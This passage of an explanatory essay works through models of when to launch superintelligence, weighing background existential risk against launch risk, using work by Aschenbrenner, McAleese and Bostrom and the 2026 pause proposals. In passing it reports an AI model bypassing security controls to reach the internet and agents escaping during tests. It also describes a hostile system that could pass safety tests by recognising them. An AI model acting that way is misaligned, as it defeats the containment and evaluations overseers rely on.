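Thorstad leaves aside whether AI might end the dangerous period, because he thinks this raises too many difficult questions for one paper. So his critique does not refute the argument for superintelligence, but it shows how much superintelligence would have to reduce risk, and for how long, for that argument to succeed.

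A comment in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online discussion of the critique, gives a more ordinary reason for optimism. As people become richer and smarter, they will probably spend more to avoid dying. Economists have developed this idea in detail.

### Growth and the price of safety

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, first published in 2020, workers and scientists either produce things to consume or make the world safer. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety work. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they move workers and research towards safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth can be more dangerous at first but improve the chance of long-term survival.

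Thorstad objected that consumption is the wrong culprit, because the largest risks come from technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend directly on technology:

h = aA^α x^β.

A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum that people could consume. They consume a fraction x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. The constant a sets the overall scale, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly safety measures reduce it.

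The planner in the model chooses x by comparing a little more consumption with a little more risk. Raising consumption C by 1% adds wellbeing in proportion to C^(1−γ), where γ again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. It also raises the hazard by about β%, which costs βhV in the same units, where V is the expected value of humanity's future. Once safety is worth paying for, the best policy keeps the two equal:

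h = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

With γ at 1.5 and V steady, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard. When γ is above 1, V levels off and the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely. When γ equals 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the cumulative hazard is infinite. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, which makes eventual catastrophe certain.

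Growth helps in three ways. People spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, can afford more safety as they get richer, and have a reason to be careful now if they expect a better future. In one simulation, the hazard is now 0.1% a year and rises for about 25 years before falling, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

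This is a small gain compared with the risks people discuss for launching superintelligence. If a badly prepared launch added more than about 1.1% of risk, the jump would do more harm than good. The safe period also arrives slowly. With the simulation's parameters, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

### What the growth result depends on

This works only if safety measures are effective enough. If β is no greater than α, people cannot reduce the hazard even by spending all their new wealth on safety, and only an endless fall in consumption could save them. In his 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner likewise warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields diminishing returns. There is some evidence that richer societies do turn towards safety, such as the sharp rise in research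 spending on alternative energy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions this rise, but takes such evidence as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

The planner also has to choose well. Safety benefits the whole world while each country pays for its own share, so governments tend to spend too little and hope that others will pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this matters with an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. The hazard is

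h = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2),

where the first factor is technology and the second is policy. At k = 0.5, the total area under the hazard curve is 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up to k = 1.5 and policy does not, the area is infinite and survival becomes impossible.

The main result also requires that people speed up all technologies together, including vaccines and other defences. Speeding up AI alone could bring a danger forward before the defences against it are ready.

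The effect of growth on step risks is less certain. A brief acceleration reduces risk as long as ζ, the exponent for how strongly danger responds to speed, is below a limit. Once people are already paying for safety, the best policy raises that limit from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 3 when β = 2 and γ = 2. This assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment has to be bought separately for every laboratory.

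A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the possibility that existential risk will rise far above its current level, with AI near the peak. If much of that increase is step risk, people would do better to reduce the risk, for example by spending a larger share of their resources on safety without slowing growth, than to get through the dangerous period faster.

In the latest version of their paper, released in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth may well be high. That rate could be higher or lower than the one AI companies are now pursuing.

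In the model, superintelligence could reduce the other risks indirectly, by making people rich. If V stays the same and consumption rises tenfold, the hazard falls by about 90% at γ = 2, by 68% at γ = 1.5 and by only 21% at γ = 1.1. These percentages are also the highest launch risks that would not reduce expected survival. They apply only if people still control the new wealth and spend enough of it on safety.

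## How long to wait: weighing background risk against launch risk

Suppose that humanity's survival is the only goal, and that a successful superintelligence would end every other existential risk. The second assumption makes an early launch look as attractive as possible, since some risk would probably remain in reality. If waiting is still better under these assumptions, the case for waiting is fairly strong.

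Waiting another year gives safety researchers more time to lower the launch risk, but it also exposes humanity to the background hazard for that year.

### McAleese's comparison

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese roughly estimates both effects, starting with the risk of launching superintelligence in 2022, when he was writing. He thinks this risk could have been 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on AI safety. He takes Ord's 10% as a lower limit because Ord assumed far more safety work than anyone had done by 2022. He settles on 50%, which he calls very uncertain. Ord's 20%, which is conditional on superintelligence arriving, would have been a better lower limit, though the 50% would still be a guess.

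He also guesses that each year of safety research lowers the launch risk by one percentage point, so researchers would need about fifty years to solve the problem. He expects progress to slow as they use up the easy ideas, but he expects more people to join the field and their experiments to become more useful as AI systems grow more like the first superintelligence. He supposes these effects roughly cancel, so the launch risk falls in a straight line.

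Natural risks add about 0.0001% a year, and all state risks together add about 0.003%. McAleese therefore finds that a year of safety research removes about 300 times as much risk as state risks add in a year. He thinks people could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk. The total would be about 3%, compared with a launch risk of 50%. On these numbers, state risks alone would not justify haste as long as safety research kept making progress.

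Ord's estimates for the other step risks come to about 8% a century. McAleese compares this with Ord's 10% for AI and concludes that taking the AI step first might reduce total risk if the other steps are more dangerous than AI, or are becoming more so.

However, comparing totals for a century doesn't settle whether to wait another year. Spread evenly, 8% a century is only about 0.09% a year, less than a tenth of the risk reduction he expects from a year of safety research. The other step risks justify haste only if much of their danger falls in the next few years. For example, a technology with a 10% chance of arriving each year and a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe on arrival would add 2% a year until it arrived, which would be enough to favor launching sooner.

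### The break-even hazard

McAleese says people should hurry if each year without superintelligence adds more than about 1% to the other risks, since a year of research removes about 1% from the launch risk. This threshold is too low when the launch risk is high, because a background catastrophe prevents a good future only if the launch would have gone well. At a launch risk of 50%, half of the futures lost to such a catastrophe would have ended badly anyway.

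Launching now gives a 50% chance of success. After a year the chance is 51%, multiplied by the chance of surviving the year. Waiting is therefore better if

(1 − h) × 0.51 > 0.50,

which holds for any h below about 2%. The break-even hazard depends on the launch risk. If the launch risk is 90% and a year of research lowers it to 89%, humanity should put up with a hazard of up to 9% a year. If research lowers it from 10% to 9%, the limit is about 1.1%.

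If the launch risk started at 50% and fell by one percentage point a year, and the background risk were below 1% a year, humanity would have the best chance of success by waiting the full fifty years until the launch risk reached zero. At a background risk of 0.09% a year, waiting would give about a 96% chance of success, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

The line seems unlikely to stay straight for so long. Lowering the launch risk from 2% to 1% seems much harder than lowering it from 50% to 49%, because it means finding half of the remaining dangers, which are probably the hardest to notice. McAleese correctly replies that uneven progress still has an average rate, but the decision to wait another year depends on what researchers will achieve in that year, which could be far above or below the average.

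### Finding the best time to launch

A simple model handles any path of progress. Let r(t) be the launch risk at time t and S(t) the chance that humanity survives until then. The overall chance of success is

P(t) = S(t) × (1 − r(t)).

The first factor shrinks by a proportion h each year. If r′ is the yearly change in launch risk, which is negative while research is making progress, the second factor grows by a proportion −r′/(1 − r). The product is highest when the two balance:

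−r′/(1 − r) = h.

People should wait while the left side is larger than h, and launch when it falls to h. If launch risk is 50% and falling by one percentage point a year, the left side is 0.01/0.5, which gives the 2% break-even again.

Now suppose that research removes a constant proportion λ of the remaining launch risk each year, so that −r′ = λr. The condition becomes λr = h(1 − r), and the best time to launch is when

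r = h/(λ + h).

Launch risk takes ln(r₀/r)/λ years to fall from r₀ to r. The table starts from a launch risk of 50%. At a rate of 2% a year, the risk initially falls by one percentage point a year, matching McAleese's figure, and then falls more slowly. At 10% a year, it falls much faster in the early years.

| Rate of safety progress (λ) | Background hazard (h) | Launch risk at the best time | Length of the wait | Chance of success |
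|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.003% a year | 0.03% | 74 years | 99.7% |
| 10% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 10% a year | 1% a year | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 2% a year | 0.003% a year | 0.15% | 290 years | 99% |
| 2% a year | 0.1% a year | 4.8% | 118 years | 85% |
| 2% a year | 1% a year | 33% | 20 years | 54% |

The 0.003% rows include only the state risks, and the 0.1% rows include roughly everything on Ord's list except AI. Launching immediately would give a 50% chance of success in every row.

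The launch risk humanity should accept depends mainly on the ratio of h to λ. If both are ten times higher, the acceptable risk stays the same, but humanity reaches it ten times sooner. If launch risk starts at 50%, launching immediately is best only if h is at least as large as λ.

Missing the best time by a few years barely lowers the chance of success. In the second row, the best wait is 39 years, but launching after 30 years still gives a 94.6% chance of success, as does launching a decade or so too late. Launching much too early is worse than launching much too late, since the chance of success is 81% after 10 years but over 90% after 100 years. Someone who is unsure of the right date should therefore lean towards waiting longer, at least if the estimates in that row are about right.

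There is a limit to how long people should wait, even if they can't tell how fast research will go. If the background hazard is h per year, waiting T years cannot give a better chance of success than exp(−hT), because humanity has to survive that long. A wait is certainly too long if this bound is below the chance of success from launching immediately. If an immediate launch has a 50% risk and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the limit is about 690 years. In this model, any hazard that never falls towards zero eventually makes even a very dangerous launch worthwhile, because humanity would otherwise die out.

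By contrast, an earlier calculation on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. It used answers from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The result was very sensitive to inputs that are hard to estimate, as are the results in the table above. Cutting λ from 10% to 2% triples the best wait at a hazard of 0.1% a year but adds only three years at a hazard of 1%.

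### Why a threatened government would launch sooner

The people who decide when to launch may care more about their own country than about humanity. A nuclear war that destroyed a country might leave most of the world's population alive, so the country's government faces a higher hazard than humanity. If the government puts its own hazard at 1% a year and humanity's is 0.1%, it will want to launch when the launch risk falls to 9%, while humanity would do better to wait until it falls to 1%.

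A race makes this worse, because each side counts the other's launch as part of its own hazard. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 5% chance each year of launching first, and that this would destroy its country. With safety progress at 10% a year, the government would accept a launch risk of 33%. The rival may learn of this, raise its estimate of its own hazard and become willing to launch sooner.

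Sharing safety research may then do less good than expected. Suppose the launch risk is 12%, and a new technique cuts it to 8%. A government that was waiting for the risk to fall to 9% now launches, even though waiting longer would have made the launch much safer. The technique still helps if that government would have launched anyway, but much of its benefit is an earlier launch rather than a safer one. If an agreement to wait had been close, publishing the technique could even increase the total risk. This is a weak reason to keep safety research secret, since the rival's launch will also be more dangerous without it. But it shows that developers need to agree on what level of launch risk is acceptable.

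### If safety research stalls

If λ falls to zero and stays there, waiting has no benefit in the model, and the best option under any positive background hazard is to launch immediately. This looks absurd when the launch risk is 50% and the hazard is 0.003% a year, because the hazard would take about 23,000 years to reach the same cumulative risk. The model produces this result because its only measure of success is whether humanity eventually reaches safety, so those thousands of years of survival have no value in it.

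A permanent stall is also very different from a temporary one. Suppose research makes no progress for twenty years and then resumes at 10% a year. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the delay lowers the chance of success from 95% to about 93%, which is still far higher than the chance if we launched during the stall. The rule for the best time only compares launching now with launching slightly later, so it can give the wrong answer if a breakthrough comes after that.

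Better researchers might end a stall. McAleese suggests that genetic engineering might produce people with greater foresight and mathematical ability. They would speed up AI development too, but he thinks they might help safety more, because developers can build AI by trial and error but may not be able to make superintelligence safe that way. He doubts that the first such generation would be ready in time. If background risk is 0.1% a year, though, waiting another 25 years for them would add only about 2.5%.

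Researchers might also find that some launch risk always remains. If it can never fall below 5%, and they remove 10% of the rest each year, the best wait at a hazard of 0.1% a year is still about 39 years, but the chance of success is about 90%, compared with 95% if the launch risk could fall to zero.

### Hardware overhang and careless developers

The model assumes that whoever decides to wait can stop everyone else from launching. That is harder when there is a hardware overhang, a large supply of cheap, powerful computers that could run a superintelligence once somebody knows how to build one. McAleese worries that many more organisations could then afford to try to build one. Small teams might have nobody working on safety, and inspectors might not know those teams exist. In the worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer.

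According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thinks that faster hardware progress is bad on balance, because more computing power lets developers rely on brute force instead of understanding their systems. It could also speed up the transition to superintelligence, leaving less time to respond to problems. He sees one possible advantage in a fast transition, since it makes a single project more likely to gain a decisive lead and end the competition.

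A careless developer can be added to the model. Suppose that a careful company can lower its launch risk from 20% to 18% by waiting a year, and that a careless rival would launch at a risk of 60%. If the chance that the rival launches during that year is u, the chance of success after waiting is

0.82(1 − u) + 0.40u,

ignoring the background hazard. This is better than the 80% from launching immediately only if u is below about 5%. So a fairly small chance of a careless launch can cancel the benefit of waiting. If u were 10% a year, the company would do better to launch at a risk of 20%, even though everybody would be safer if both developers waited.

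McAleese considers responses to this problem other than hurrying. Large companies could keep buying hardware so that one of them is ready to build superintelligence before small teams can afford it, but he accepts that this could speed up AI and waste time that could go to safety work. He sees more promise in slowing hardware progress, though chip makers have strong reasons to resist. He thinks it would be easier to deny untrustworthy organisations access to large amounts of computing power. Either of these last two measures would lower u without bringing the launch forward.

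The timing of a pause may also matter. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If the supply of computers grew at the same pace, it would be 32 times larger after five years. A long pause that began after machines could do nearly all human work might therefore create a much larger overhang than one that began earlier, unless the pause also covered hardware.

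### War during the wait

A war between great powers can shorten the optimal waiting time even if it has no chance of ending humanity, because it can raise the launch risk. McAleese thinks a society under severe strain from climate change might also be more willing to try a risky technology, hoping it would help.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that humanity would survive but that would raise the launch risk by ten percentage points. Waiting a year then adds 0.1 points to the expected launch risk. If the launch risk is 10%, this is slightly more than the 0.09 points that a 0.1% annual background hazard adds to the total risk. Leaving out survivable wars could therefore understate the risk added by waiting by half.

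This doubles a small number, and a good rate of safety progress would still outweigh it. Waiting could also reduce the risk, because some of the time could go into improving relations between the countries developing AI. If those relations are bad now and likely to be better in ten years, the launch risk may fall even if technical research makes little progress.

### The Great Filter objection

All these calculations would be wrong if the background hazard were far higher than it looks. *Superintelligence 27* describes Kenzi Amodei's argument that it might be. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars but have never seen a sign of another civilisation. If civilisations often spread through space, some should be visible. So at least one stage between the formation of a star and the rise of a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass, an obstacle called the Great Filter.

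The filter may lie in the past. For example, life could almost never begin. If the filter lies ahead, civilisations like ours nearly always fail before they spread into space. One way of reasoning from our own existence makes a future filter more probable. If reaching our stage were easy, many more observers would reach it, so we should be less surprised to be among them. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

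Amodei then argues that a future filter is unlikely to be the kind of AI Bostrom fears. A hostile superintelligence that turned everything it could reach into computers or paperclips would be just as visible as the civilisation it destroyed. Since astronomers see neither, the danger probably comes earlier. If so, h is higher than people think, perhaps because of some risk nobody has thought of, and there is more reason to hurry.

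One reader of the notes pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising space, so the lack of visible machines doesn't rule out AI as the filter. A safe superintelligence might also choose to stay inconspicuous, so successful civilisations could be common and invisible. Another reader thought that the known risks before AI, even combined, were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and that this made it more likely that the filter was behind us.

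The argument also gives us little reason to think that hurrying to develop superintelligence would save us. If civilisations often die out before they develop it, some of them presumably hurried. If hurrying often worked, and success usually led to visible expansion, astronomers should see the results. A future filter strong enough to explain why they don't would have to stop hasty civilisations as well as patient ones.

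The objection is a reason to be somewhat less certain about the hazard h. But at a launch risk of 50% and McAleese's rate of progress, h would have to exceed 2% a year to favour an immediate launch. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next fifty years. The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is too ambiguous to support such a high figure without more direct evidence.

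### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that society might need "the option to buy time". Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools that would make a pause possible, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

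The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Carrying out that agreement would be harder, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House later that month. By the start of December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

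The companies announced more specific measures on 30 November. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require independent audits. According to Ya Libnan, he also wants it to require a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a new model to build the next one.

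These delays are short compared with the decades in the table of best waiting times. It would take 90-day pauses on four successive models, or 14-day pauses on 26, to add up to a year. The same method can be applied to a delay of a year or two, and the next table gives the number of percentage points by which the extra time would have to reduce launch risk to be worthwhile.

| Launch risk without the delay | Background hazard | Reduction needed from one year | Reduction needed from two years |
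|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% a year | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 1% a year | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 0.1% a year | 0.09 points | 0.18 points |
| 10% | 1% a year | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year would be enough to justify waiting in every row, though only just in the last. On Ord's figures, the background hazard is near 0.1% a year, so safety research would need to reduce launch risk at only a tenth of McAleese's rate or less. The rows with a 1% hazard matter to people who think that existing AI, or conflict over who will control superintelligence, has already made the world much more dangerous. For everyone else, the background hazard is a weak objection to a delay of a year or two.

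The stronger objection is that a pause might not produce a year's worth of safety. Some signs are good. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and related work, and the company is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. But smaller research projects continue, and he expects them to make up part of the lost time. The 14-day rule is better targeted, because it limits only research on making models more capable and leaves the company free to use the new model for safety work.

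The value of a pause also depends on who pauses. If one careful company stops while careless rivals continue, the risk of a careless launch can easily outweigh the benefit of six weeks of extra research. In September, OpenAI paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security controls to reach the internet. Business Standard reports that the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. Amodei argues that only a law can make every developer comply. An American law would still leave foreign developers free to continue, which is why the employees asked for an international effort.

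OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. This would divide one large step into several smaller ones, with a chance to stop between them. A more limited superintelligence might have a much lower launch risk, but it might also do less about pandemics or war, so more of the background hazard would remain. The remaining hazard could be worth accepting for a safer launch while the background hazard is only about 0.1% a year.

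David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's rules would protect large companies because small ones could not afford to comply. Ya Libnan quotes him as saying the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use. He may be right about the cost, but if the goal is survival, having fewer developers at the frontier could make a pause easier to enforce, as McAleese argued about hardware. Exempting small models would answer part of Sacks's objection, but legislators would have to keep lowering the size limit as cheaper computers made small models more capable.

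## Whose survival counts: how the answer changes the best time

The launch dates worked out so far are based on a single goal, humanity's survival. If someone dies of cancer while the world waits for safer AI, her death doesn't change the calculation because humanity survives, but she might well think it should.

On the impersonal view, everyone who might ever live counts, including people who will exist only if we make certain choices. On the person-affecting view, in the sense used here, only people alive now count. Human extinction would be terrible on both views, but on the impersonal view the loss includes every generation that would have followed, as well as the roughly eight billion people alive now.

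### Why the impersonal view permits long delays

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded that utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. He concluded this despite an apparent reason to hurry. With very advanced technology, the part of the universe that humans can reach could support an enormous number of happy people, and every year of delay in settling it means that some of those lives never happen.

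For example, suppose a settled universe would stay habitable for a billion years, each equally valuable. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the value, while raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point gains 1% of it. That gain is worth a delay of at least ten million years. If the universe stayed habitable for only a million years, the same increase in the chance of settlement would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

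Nobody could safely wait that long, because a background hazard of 0.1% a year would almost certainly cause a catastrophe first. Even over a 39-year wait, the hazard reduces humanity's chance of survival by about 4%, while the lost time amounts to a few millionths of 1% of the future. On the impersonal view, then, nearly all the loss from waiting comes from the background hazard, so a model that counts only humanity's survival is a good approximation.

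According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use the term for what would be lost if humanity never settled the universe, for example because an asteroid killed everyone. Bostrom originally used it for the much smaller loss from settling the universe late.

### Ordinary death as a state risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what launch date would be best for people alive now. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He models this as a constant 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year.

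For an individual, death from ordinary causes is a state risk that lasts until someone cures ageing. Its hazard is 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the 0.1% background hazard that Ord's figures imply for humanity. It is about 800 times humanity's hazard from state risks alone.

A successful superintelligence might develop treatments that keep people young. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching now at a launch risk of r gives an expected (1 − r) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better whenever

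r < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He remarks that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

The 97% figure depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The limit would also be lower if people could wait for a safer launch.

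The figure looks even stranger when averaged over people. Bostrom notes that r can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call it a success.

### The best date for people alive now

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, so that survivors of the launch can expect 1/m₁ more years. Putting off the launch by a year has three effects on a living person's expected lifespan:

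- She gets to live through that year, which adds 1 year.
- She may die before the launch, which has probability m₀ and costs her the (1 − r)/m₁ years she could have expected.
- Safety research lowers the launch risk by λr, which adds λr/m₁ years.

At the best date, the gains equal the loss:

1 + λr/m₁ = m₀(1 − r)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for r gives

r = (m₀ − m₁)/(λ + m₀).

This is almost the same as the rule for humanity's survival, r = h/(λ + h). Binder published a version of that rule in 2021. Here the personal death rate replaces the background hazard, and subtracting m₁ accounts for the value of the year spent waiting. If safety research makes no progress, λ is zero and the formula gives 97% again.

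With λ at 10% a year, the best launch risk is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives 18.6% after 9.4 years. The figures differ slightly because he takes 10% progress to mean that the risk falls by exactly a tenth each year, which is a continuous rate of about 10.5%.

The next table compares several launch dates, using a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

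| Launch date | Launch risk | Chance that humanity reaches safety | Average remaining life of people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | 80% | 900 years |
| After 20 years | 7% | 91% | 810 years |
| After 39 years | 1% | 95% | 550 years |
| Never | None | 0% | 40 years |

The best launch date for people alive now is about thirty years earlier than the best date for humanity's survival, and choosing the earlier date lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. But waiting 20 years instead of nine and a half would achieve about three quarters of the possible improvement in that chance, while reducing living people's expected lifespan by only about a tenth. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, but also somewhat about the future, could therefore favour a much later launch than someone who cares only about the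 living.

The constant death rate also makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. That is a third of the rate in his model. Most people are young enough to have a low chance of dying soon, so about 8% of today's population would die during a ten-year wait, rather than the 22% that a constant rate of 2.5% implies.

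The formula still works if the death rate changes, as long as m₀ is the death rate at the launch date among people alive today. At a rate of 1%, which allows for these people getting older before launch, the best launch risk is about 8% and the best wait is about 18 years. This more realistic rate nearly doubles the wait, even for someone who gives future people no weight.

### Who gains from haste

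The best date also depends on a person's age and health. Under the formula, someone with ten years left, who has a death rate of about 10% a year, should accept a launch risk of almost 50%. Someone with sixty years left should wait 13 years, until the risk falls to about 14%.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A prioritarian government, which gives extra weight to the worst off, would therefore launch sooner than one that weighs everyone equally.

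This depends on who counts as badly off. If seventy years is a full life and later years add little, the young have the strongest claim, because they have not yet had their seventy years and an early launch could take those years from them. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because illness and loneliness make old age worse than it would be after a cure for ageing. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to extend their own.

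### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom adds several complications to the basic model. The table shows how the best wait changes when launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 11.3 years |
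| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before | 8.4 years |

Discounting matters more than the second row suggests. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years have a present value of about 33 years, and 40 expected years have a present value of about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If safety research made no progress, launching would be better than never launching only if the risk were below about 44%. The 97% figure therefore holds only if people care about the distant parts of their own lives almost as much as about next year.

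When life after the launch is much better than life before it, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life becomes twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

However good life after superintelligence might be, though, it cannot justify an arbitrarily risky launch, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, launching is never best while the risk is above about 34%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is therefore always at least three and a half years.

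The last row allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus for playing. Bostrom uses a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics, and this lengthens the wait by less than two years. But those studies asked people about their own health, and people might be much more cautious about a gamble with everyone's lives.

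Whatever the assumptions, the best wait depends heavily on how fast safety research goes. Slower research can lengthen the wait or eliminate it. In the basic model, with a 50% starting risk, the best wait is 1.7 years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, and 9.4 years if it removes 10%. At 1% a year, launching immediately is best, because people would die much faster than the launch became safer.

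### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

The models so far have assumed that people could launch at any time. In reality, people first have to build a system they could launch, and safety research may go much faster once they have it. Researchers could then test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work.

Bostrom models this as a burst of progress that fades. The table follows one of his eight scenarios from a starting risk of 50%.

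| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed, per year | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| First tests of the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 27% |
| Further fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 16% |

The first four months with the system remove 30% of the remaining risk, more than the 23% removed in the five years before it. The best policy is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists and launch at a risk of 20%. If people can also choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip the first five years, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%.

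The exact lengths of these pauses deserve little weight. Across the eight scenarios, the best pause is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which the assumed stages end. Bostrom chose the stage lengths and rates to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. The general conclusion that a pause of a given length is worth more when researchers can learn more from it is more reliable.

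Another problem with hurrying first and pausing later is that the developer, or group of developers, must be able to stop once the system exists. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, but he thinks any current lead is only a few months. A company that races to the capability may have rivals so close behind that it cannot pause for 1.3 years. It would then miss both the slow early research and the fast later research.

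Keeping a finished system unlaunched may also be dangerous. Someone could steal it, or it could escape during tests, as less capable agents have already done. If nearly finished systems make the rest of the world more dangerous, long pauses do more harm. In the scenario above, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause from 5 years to 1.3 years if the starting risk is 95%, but doesn't change it if the starting risk is 50%.

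### Testing instead of fixing a date

Research can make a system safer and also show how safe it already is. If tests provide that information, people should decide what to do as each result comes in, rather than choose a launch date in advance.

In Bostrom's model of testing, the launch risk when the system is ready is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by a fifth. A system with launch risk r fails the test with probability r. The average risk is 40% by the first test. By Bayes' theorem, the estimate then falls to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails.

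Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In one scenario, it adds about a year to the wait and cuts the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it lets people launch two years earlier, at a slightly higher average risk. The benefit is small in every scenario, at most 3.6% of expected wellbeing, but Bostrom assumed that tests were infrequent and not very sensitive.

He points out that tests help only if decision-makers respond to the results. The tests also have to be hard to fool. A hostile system that understood it was being tested could pass every time, which would make people more confident without making them safer.

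### Objections about future people

Bostrom does not recommend in his paper that governments adopt its launch dates. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, like one faction in a "moral parliament" where different theories have votes. He had also planned to analyse timing on the impersonal view, but left that out because the paper was already long.

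In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this limitation "a kind of deniability clause", which allows Bostrom to present a case for haste and disown it when challenged. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, when a badly timed superintelligence might prevent the other analysis from appearing at all.

Philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and Bostrom had already written a good deal from the impersonal perspective. But the surgery comparison and the sailing slogan are easy to repeat without the qualifications. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

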